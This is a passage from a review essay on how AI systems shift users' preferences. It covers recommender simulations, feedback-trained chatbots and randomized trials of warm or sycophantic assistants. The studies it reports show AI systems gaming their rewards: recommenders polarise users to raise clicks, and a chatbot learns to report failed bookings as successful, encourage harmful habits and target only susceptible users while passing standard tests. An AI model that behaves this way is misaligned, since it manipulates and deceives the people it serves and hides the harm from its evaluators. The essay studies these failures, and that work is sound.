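Bob's case shows that changing a person can increase a system's reward, but not that an ordinary learning algorithm would discover this by trial and error. Researchers have used simulated people to test whether one would. In a simulation, they can read a person's preferences directly, rerun the same person without the system, and leave a harmful system running long after a trial with real users would have to stop. But the researchers have to decide how the simulated people change.

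### Hidden incentives and the outer loop

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. Examples include induced drift in people's reactions and changes in who uses the system, as when moderate readers leave a site that shows inflammatory news.

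An incentive to cause such a shift can exist without affecting a learner whose training doesn't reflect the later benefit. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and call it revealed if the learner would come to act on it. They built small tests to see which training methods reveal it.

The first test contains no people. At each step the learner guesses two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the noise from A at the next step, so it lowers the total expected error whenever the variance of that noise is above 0.25.

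An ordinary learner, which adjusts its guesses to reduce the error it has just made, kept guessing close to zero and passed the test. The researchers then kept the same measure of error but added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed. A learner whose guess for B happened to be above 0.5 had easier targets from then on, so it scored well and the outer loop copied it.

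In the second test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by one point at the next step. All the learners had a horizon of one step, so they should never have cooperated, but many of those with an outer loop did.

A few learners cooperated even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It seldom changed its move, so most of its cooperative steps directly followed other cooperative steps and received the extra point, which made its estimate of cooperation's value too high. This happened only from a specially arranged start. Still, setting the horizon to one step evidently doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, which weakens the case for a short horizon as a safeguard.

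Companies can create an outer loop without any special algorithm. If a developer tests five versions of an assistant for a month and keeps the one with the most hearts at the end, the developer is selecting for whatever that version did to its users during the month.

### Why swapping environments failed for the recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next step easier has moved on by the time the benefit arrives, so another learner receives it and the outer loop no longer favours the first. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, except in a population of ten with replacement after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

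The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender learns to predict which article a reader will click, and puts one type of article at the top of the page. Readers' interest in the top article's topic then always rises, because repetition makes claims seem truer. Their loyalty to the site changes in proportion to how much the top article interests them, and loyal types visit more often.

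These rules produce drift under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would add to it. With population-based training as the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience. The outer loop added drift only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, it caused less drift than ordinary training.

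Context swapping made no clear difference to this drift. In the small tests, the same behaviour is best in every copy of the environment, so a learner loses nothing by moving. The 20 copies of the news site, however, began with identical readers whose tastes then diverged, so a learner that had adapted to one audience could be moved to another with different tastes. Swapping mostly slowed learning. Since the tastes of real audiences also diverge, context swapping looks unpromising for real products, at least in this form.

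### Polarise first, profit later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender designed to plan ahead. By their definition, a recommender exploits *user tampering* if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect people's later preferences. This excludes recommenders that change preferences only as a side effect.

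In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It uses Q-learning to maximise clicks. Each user starts with a probability of clicking on articles from each source. For a "strong left" user, this is 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for each of the other two. An article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which heavy exposure to opposing views hardened people's own.

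With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. It then exploited this change by recommending left-wing articles. The recommender exploited tampering with four of the five types of user, all but the centrist.

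This strategy needs only a little polarisation to increase clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate yield 12 clicks. If the recommender replaces seven of them with right-wing articles at a 10% click rate, it gets 0.7 clicks from those and needs 11.3 from the remaining 23 to match that total. The user's click rate on left-wing articles therefore only has to rise from 40% to just over 49% for the strategy to yield more clicks. If it reaches the 75% limit, the session yields about 18 clicks.

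The users in this simulation can't leave, get bored or become less partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that they greatly simplified polarisation, because they wanted to test whether a learner would exploit it if it existed. They chose a simple form of Q-learning for this test because it provably converges on the best policy. The large neural networks in commercial recommenders have no such guarantee, so they might miss the strategy or find one that nobody thought to simulate.

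### Penalising departures from safe shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict and limit drift in users' preferences before a company releases a recommender.

In their simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and users enjoy items that lie close to it. All users start near 130 degrees. At each step they move towards preferences that suit the content they expect to see, without giving up too much enjoyment by their present standards. This rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. The researchers also made users near 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly than other users, so that a recommender could earn more engagement by moving people there.

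A recommender that maximised engagement over a long horizon drove users' preferences into a single region of the circle. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. When users saw random recommendations, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite region.

A company can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers trained a model to infer them, and how they changed, from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model did this almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule, but the researchers had to supply a formula for how preferences lead to choices.

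To decide which drift is unwanted, they listed two *safe shifts*, changes that a designer is prepared to trust: no change at all, and the change that happens under random recommendations, which they treated as roughly natural. They then scored each item a user picks by the user's current preferences, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had under random recommendations. The penalised recommenders maximise the sum of these scores, so moving people to tastes that only their changed selves would endorse adds little to the total.

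| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues report that the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. Both percentages compare totals in the last column, where the long-horizon recommender scored 6.33, the myopic one 9.69 and the penalised one 16.05. They don't measure how many users changed or how far preferences moved. The 40% gap is also less impressive than it sounds, because the penalised recommender was trained on the same total used to evaluate it.

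The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement, as measured by current preferences, by 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement probably wouldn't. The penalty would also discourage changes that people welcome, such as a growing love of jazz that random recommendations would never have started. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

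They also trained recommenders entirely on the learned model of users, as a company would have to. The penalised recommender still scored 15.52 by the users' true preferences, but the learned model overestimated the unpenalised one's total, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly, but its largest error favoured the more manipulative recommender. If a company approved any recommender that scored above a fixed threshold instead of comparing candidates, such an error could lead it to approve a harmful one.

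### Chatbots and the susceptible 2%

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot as the learner in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models, or another copy of the same one, played the users. The researchers repeatedly collected feedback on the latest version and updated it, until user satisfaction stopped rising.

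These simulated people hardly change. Each conversation lasts one or two exchanges, and the outcome depends on which replies a given person rewards. The closest case to induced drift is in conversations about a risky choice, where users who go ahead have a good experience and then rate the assistant higher. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, but argue that a few real users may behave this way.

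Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already received safety training. It learned to encourage users' destructive habits in therapy-like conversations, to report failed bookings as successful, and to agree with even extreme political views. The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar problems after the same training.

The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. These users had different background descriptions from everyone else, and the model learned to tell the two groups apart and behave badly only with the 2%. In the main version, the descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held with other cues. Such behaviour would barely affect an average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed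 no difference between this model and the original.

The attempted remedies worked only in part:

- Adding safety examples to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of making them.

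According to the theory, longer horizons should make influence more rewarding. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attributed this to a weakness in their training method, so the prediction remains untested for chatbots of this kind.

The study involved no real users, and the same research group wrote the descriptions and feedback instructions that made some simulated users susceptible. But the study relies only on the modest assumption that a small minority of people sometimes reward replies that are bad for them. OpenAI's withdrawn 2025 update has since made that assumption look reasonable.

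### An emotion score without a memory

*RLVER*, from the Chinese company Tencent, trains a model using an emotion score as the reward. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays a person with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model being trained, DeepSeek-V3 estimates how the reply made this person feel, raises or lowers the score by up to 10 points, and writes the person's next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward depends only on the final score.

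Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a benchmark of supportive conversations. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user fully satisfied rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended very badly fell from 76% to 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that led the benchmark at the time, scored 82.4.

The benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, in 100 new situations. When the researchers replaced it with a more reserved user, who accepted fewer of the chatbot's approaches and disclosed less, the trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, so a good part of the original score depends on how easily the simulated user is pleased. Training with the reserved user from the start gave worse results on both versions of the benchmark, perhaps because a weak model received too little positive feedback to learn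 from.

The simulated user's instructions contain the personality, the background, the current emotion score and the current conversation, but nothing about earlier conversations. The user could tire of a phrase within ten turns, but the next conversation always begins with someone who has never met the chatbot, so a line that works in the first conversation can work just as well in the five-hundredth. Neither long-run habituation nor a baseline that rises over weeks can appear in this training.

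The paper reports that models trained without a written reasoning step before each reply tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". They scored lower than models trained with that step, though still far above the original model. A regular user would hear the phrase every day, but the reward does not encourage variation between conversations. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' work have the same limitation, since each of their short conversations also stands alone.

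### Simulated shoppers and listeners in 2026

Some newer simulations give their users a memory of past choices. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys. Each simulated buyer starts with a profile drawn from a real person's purchases, records its choices, and periodically rewrites the profile based on them. The recommender learns to predict the next purchase, and the researchers retrain it on the new choices in each of 15 cycles.

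One simulation study compared traditional recommenders, which score each item separately, with generative ones, which produce a code for the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces words. The generative recommenders generally kept each buyer's suggestions more varied, and different buyers' suggestions became alike more slowly. However, the codes they produced still became concentrated on fewer patterns. Larger models kept more of the variety.

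Memory alone doesn't let this simulation capture fading enjoyment, because each buyer has to pick one item from the list in every cycle. A bored buyer can switch to another item but can't skip a purchase, so the number of purchases never falls and the recommender gets no sign that people are enjoying its suggestions less.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, varied how often simulated people follow recommendations, from never to always. They used the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm to simulate two years with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly. When the simulated people chose for themselves, they picked from a set that was 40% generally popular items, 40% their own past favourites and 20% items new to them.

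At the end of the two years, the more often people had followed recommendations, the more evenly they usually spread their consumption across items, especially in music. But within every run, each person's consumption became less even over time. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. Choices narrowed at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero, where the recommender could not have had any effect. The more likely cause is the rule for independent choice, which keeps offering people what they chose before. Much of the narrowing in this simulation would therefore count as natural drift.

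The effect on the whole market is easier to attribute to the recommender. With one recommender on the Amazon data, inequality between items' sales was 0.71 when people ignored the recommender and 0.95 when they always followed it. The scale runs from 0, when all items sell equally, to nearly 1, when one item gets every sale. The people and their independent tastes began the same in both cases, so the recommender caused the difference. On Last.fm, the differences were small.

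### Where the drift comes from

Simulated people change according to rules that researchers choose, and different rules can lead to conflicting predictions about the same product. Suppose the chat assistant from the first section added its warm closing line to every reply. Readers modelled as in Krueger and colleagues' simulation would grow fonder of the line each week, because showing them something always raises their interest in it. RLVER's simulated user would like it as much in week six as in week one. The users in the original example were sending a third as many hearts by week six.

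In the studies with an explicit rule for how tastes change, tastes either harden or move towards what the system offers. These rules suit questions about polarisation, but none makes people tire of something because they have seen it too often. Such habituation could also change what a learner does. If a recommender had polarised its left-wing users, they might tire of left-wing articles by the third quarter of the session, and polarising them would then no longer increase its total reward.

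Language models can simulate users without anyone having to write an equation for how they react, but they introduce biases. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examined simulators that give each user a set of tastes and, separately, a level of activity that should affect only how long the user browses. But the activity level also changed what the simulated users appeared to like, which distorted their satisfaction ratings. Developers who compared recommenders by those ratings could choose one that scored well because of this flaw in the simulator.

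Carroll and colleagues proposed learning the rule from records of behaviour, which is better in principle. In their test, though, the records came from simulated users who followed a rule the researchers had picked, in a world they had set up so that manipulation would be rewarded. Real records would mix natural drift, induced drift and changes in how people use the rating buttons. To separate these, a developer would need data from real people who had used different versions of a system for weeks, ideally with the versions assigned at random.

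## Trials in which people used emotionally warm AI for weeks

Since 2025, several research groups have randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot and followed them for weeks. The most detailed trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), followed 2,028 British adults who were asked to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. It provides the best evidence so far that people can enjoy an AI less while growing more attached to it. The effects are mostly small, and some of the most striking numbers come from non-randomised comparisons.

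### A dial for warmth

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers before the model produces its next word. A *steering vector* is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. If h is the activations and v is the vector, the steered model continues from

h + λv

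instead of from h. The multiplier λ sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, a positive λ adds the trait, and a negative λ pushes the model towards the opposite.

Kirk and colleagues built a vector for what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They used language models to write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the replies as steadily more relationship-seeking and barely less coherent as the dose rose.

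A written instruction can also make a model warm, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a change of style mid-conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. People who talked to the warmer versions probably got more agreement too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

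### Who was compared with whom

Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five doses, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without summaries of their earlier chats. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. Of the people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

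In a separate study, 1,506 other people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues again randomised the dose, topic and memory, but they did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single session.

| Comparison | Random assignment? |
|---|---|
| Warm models (doses above 0) against cold ones (below 0) | Yes |
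| Emotional topics against political ones | Yes |
| Memory of earlier chats against none | Yes |
| Early sessions against late ones | No |
| A month of conversations against one session | No |

If ratings change differently over the month in the warm and cold groups, the difference in warmth is the likely cause. A trend that both groups share could also come from boredom with the surveys or the arrival of summer.

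### Less engaging, harder to leave

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the cold models more engaging.

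This differs from the experience of the imaginary assistant's users, who came to find plain replies curt. Those users received both warm and plain replies, whereas each person in the trial used only one version of the AI. The cold group had no recent warm replies from the study's AI to compare theirs with, so the trial couldn't show whether warm replies lower people's opinion of plain ones.

Participants rated warm and cold models almost equally helpful (a difference of 0.22 points), and the gap stayed small all month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people habituated to the pleasure of the conversation but not to its usefulness. However, in their data, helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for political ones, which complicates that conclusion. People may have run out of problems that a chatbot could help with.

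The researchers measured attachment mainly by how strongly participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." They call this *separation distress*. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was also steeper at higher doses.

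Participants' intentions showed a similar effect. After a month, people who had used the warm models rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship almost 6 points higher than those who had used the cold ones, after adjustment for their initial answers. In the single-session study, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

To test attachment, Kirk and colleagues also told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then let them either spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI or finish immediately for the same pay. In the four-week trial, 44% stayed to say goodbye. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, but that comparison was not randomised. How often people said goodbye did not differ reliably on average between warm and cold models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of those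 goodbyes were evidently unhappy, since 16% of the people who said them felt more negative towards that version afterwards.

### The 23 percent

These averages could hide some participants losing interest while others grew attached. The researchers therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting. They based liking on the daily ratings of engagement and likeability, and wanting on the weekly ratings of sadness.

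| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the last group as showing signals of dependency formation. The 23% includes participants from every condition, even those who spent the month discussing policy with a cold model, so it doesn't measure the effect of warm AI. In the randomised comparison, using a warm model instead of a cold one increased the share of people in this group by roughly 4 percentage points, or about one person in 23. Combining a warm model with emotional topics, compared with a cold model and political topics, added about one person in 11.

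The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a slight drop in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough to place someone in the last group. The measure of wanting is also indirect. Addiction researchers infer wanting from what people do to get something, but these participants were paid to talk to the AI on a fixed schedule. Sadness at the end of the week is a reasonable early sign of attachment, but it is far from compulsive use.

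### Moderate warmth pleases most

Engagement, attachment, the sense that the AI was a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5. At the full dose of 1, people liked the model less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

To see where commercial products fall on this curve, they scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the steered model at a dose of 0.28, and newer models were warmer by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A developer who trained on ratings like these would have had a reason to add warmth up to the curve's peak. That peak suggests a limit to escalation that the simplest baseline model lacks. But each participant's dose stayed the same all month, so the trial doesn't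 show whether people used to a dose of 0.5 would come to prefer 0.7.

The warm models did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent with only very small average effects in either direction, although a few people could still have gained or lost a lot.

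The null result is from comparing one chatbot with another, because the trial had no group without AI. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a non-randomised comparison with the single-session group, the political group looked better off and the emotional group about the same. Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional conversations take time away from something more beneficial.

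Beliefs about AI changed more than wellbeing did. Users of the warm models placed their AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They also rated AI systems in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually having consciousness and feelings. The last effect did not appear after a single session.

### What a first rating leaves out

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the first-session ratings were the closest to what paid raters give. A reward model built from them would have predicted an 11-point advantage in engagement for warm models. That is about one and a half times the average advantage over the month (7.4 points) and nearly three times the advantage in the last session (4 points).

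Collecting ratings later wouldn't have changed which model won, since the warm versions were still ahead after twenty sessions. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same speed, it would have closed after about eleven more sessions, but fading responses usually level off. The overstatement matters most when warmth is weighed against something else. If a developer's reward also included accuracy, and the warm model scored 6 points lower on it, the warm model would lead by 5 points overall using first-session ratings but trail by 2 using ratings from the twentieth session.

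Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with an AI or a human. People who had chosen an AI and got one rated the conversation much higher than those who talked to a human did. People who had chosen a human but got an AI mostly rated it about the same as a human conversation. The AI's replies to both groups were equally empathetic according to an automated check, so the difference probably lay in how people received them. Most ratings of a commercial chatbot come from people who chose to use it, so they will be biased upward.

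### Whom people turn to next

After the chat, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose for a future emotional conversation. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again.

The numbers in each group allow a further comparison, with what people chose at the start.

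| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing AI barely rose among people who talked to one and fell by almost 17 points among people who talked to a human. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after were not worded identically, but it suggests that most of the gap came from people being pleasantly surprised by the strangers they talked to. Participants who talked to a human did find their partner much less judgmental than they had expected.

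The longer study, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both.

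| Topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% to 31.9% | 82.1% to 76.5% |

The last row is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so news about AI or a month of surveys could have contributed to the change. The differences between topics are better evidence, because all three groups used ChatGPT daily and answered the same questions. Preference for AI rose reliably more in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal one. Only the personal group differed reliably from the non-personal one in the decline in choosing humans.

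Before the first conversation, however, 31.6% of the personal group would already have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce between groups of about 330. The researchers had enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only those who kept up the daily task and surveys. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have dropped out of the personal group more often. The analysis adjusts for initial preferences, but that can't fully correct for who dropped out.

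Within the study, people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose an AI afterwards. But the study didn't assign the amount of validation, and people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have confided in it more and so received more sympathetic replies. Similarly, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* that participants in this trial who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, but that this doesn't establish what caused what.

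### Agreement at a price

Shi and colleagues measured whom people would turn to, but not how they felt about the people already in their lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied those feelings for three weeks in 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. The three AIs were GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants with an AI had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was often considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

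People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They also came closer to treating the AI as equal to friends and family as a source of personal advice. This difference appeared early and persisted without clearly growing.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference in social satisfaction to a raised standard: once an AI understands people easily, they expect more from everyone else. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The result resembles the lottery winners who took less pleasure in breakfast, and of these trials it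 comes closest to showing a baseline that rises in the rest of a person's life and not just within the app. A separate experiment with 592 people is consistent with this explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem.

This is still weak evidence for such a large claim. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, the difference was a fifth of a point, and the researchers did not randomise how understood people felt. The group without AI completed surveys only at the start and end, so we can't tell from the weekly comparison whether sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction or neutral AI raised it.

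Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three single-session experiments on the appeal of sycophantic AI, with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 participants talked to an AI about a real quarrel from their past, and the AI either took their side or didn't. Those it sided with felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were 13% more inclined to return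 to it.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that agreement lets people keep a good opinion of themselves without having to change anything. Participants often mistook agreement for fairness and called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "honest". Replies in a machine-like style made people feel just as justified as friendly ones did, so the friendly tone was not the source of the effect on their judgment. A developer who reduced the warmth but kept the agreement would therefore not fix this problem.

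Their experiments had no neutral AI, so people may have preferred the sycophantic one partly because they disliked an AI that told them they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave their 500 participants a neutral option, and most still preferred the sycophantic one. In both cases people chose after minutes of use, as did the testers who approved of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

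### Other explanations

Novelty wearing off can't fully explain Kirk and colleagues' results. If people had simply tired of talking to a chatbot, ratings of the cold models should have fallen too. The novelty of the warm manner may have faded, but that is hard to distinguish from habituation. One test would be whether the appeal returned after a break of a few weeks, as it often does in laboratory experiments, but the trial did not include such a break.

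Ratings do not always fade. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by the AI over three weeks, while their other ratings stayed flat or dipped slightly. Kirk and colleagues found that this feeling declined. The trials differed in country, model, topics and frequency of use, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues asked 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai to talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks, and compared their ratings of it with their earlier ratings of their own companions. On a measure of how much the AI felt like a friend, the plain chatbot scored lower by 0.56 points in the first week, 1.01 in the second, 0.92 in the third and 0.64 in the fourth. Most other measures also dipped in week two and then recovered. Only 84 people remained by the end,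 and those who left may have been the ones who disliked the chatbot. The study also had no control group, so it is mainly useful as a reason not to draw a straight line through two measurements.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone asked every Friday whether they are sad to stop talking to an AI can guess what the study is about. Such *demand effects* could explain part of the rise in separation distress in all groups. They are less likely to explain the differences between warm and cold models, because everyone answered the same questions. However, a chatbot that talks about its feelings also gives participants a hint about the study's purpose. The goodbye test was harder to fake, but it may partly have measured politeness.

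Ordinary learning is a more serious rival explanation, especially for Shi and colleagues' results. People who had never discussed a personal problem with ChatGPT found out what it was like, and some decided it was useful. That would explain why only personal and open-ended conversations changed their preferences, since talking about non-personal topics teaches people little about emotional support. A preference change based on accurate information isn't worrying, but it is still induced drift. A log of reactions would look similar whether users had learned something true or come to depend on the AI.

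Attachment may also do no harm. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They consider their results different because participants also came to feel less understood and their wellbeing did not improve, though it did not measurably worsen either. Surveys of longer use have mixed results. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which stronger attachment to AI companions was associated with higher wellbeing but a less clear sense of self. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 331 people who kept using chatbots. The number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, and sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. Neither survey assigned anyone to use a chatbot, so lonely people may have sought out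 AI companions rather than become lonely because of them.

### An AI that did not learn from its users

In all of these trials, the researchers chose how the AI would behave and did not retrain it on participants' reactions. Some of Kirk and colleagues' models received summaries of earlier chats, but a participant's high ratings for warmth did not make the model any warmer the next day. The trials therefore tested how an AI changes people, but not how those people would then change the AI. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, and Hopkins and colleagues describe a possible cycle of affirmation and continued use. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper tested the full loop from AI to people and back.

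The amplification of an error in such a loop depends on k, which is how much people's preferred warmth changes when the warmth they receive rises by one unit. None of the trials measured k. Kirk and colleagues asked people how warm an ideal assistant should be, but only before the first conversation. A similar trial could measure k by letting participants set the dial themselves after the last conversation. If people who had spent a month at 0.5 set it 0.3 higher, on average, than people who had spent a month at −0.5, k would be about 0.3. Retraining would then turn a constant error of 0.1 into a drift of about 0.14. If they set it 0.9 higher, the same error would grow to 1, the top of the range that the trial tested.

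## Experiments on errors passed between people and models

The chatbot trials did not test how an error passes from people into a model and back, but shorter experiments have tested parts of this process. They involve two loops, either of which can make a small error grow. In a loop through the person, a model's output changes how people judge or feel, and their changed reactions train the next model. In a loop through the data, people judge as they did before, but the model's output determines what they judge, and the model trained on their answers learns the wrong lesson.

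### Sad faces

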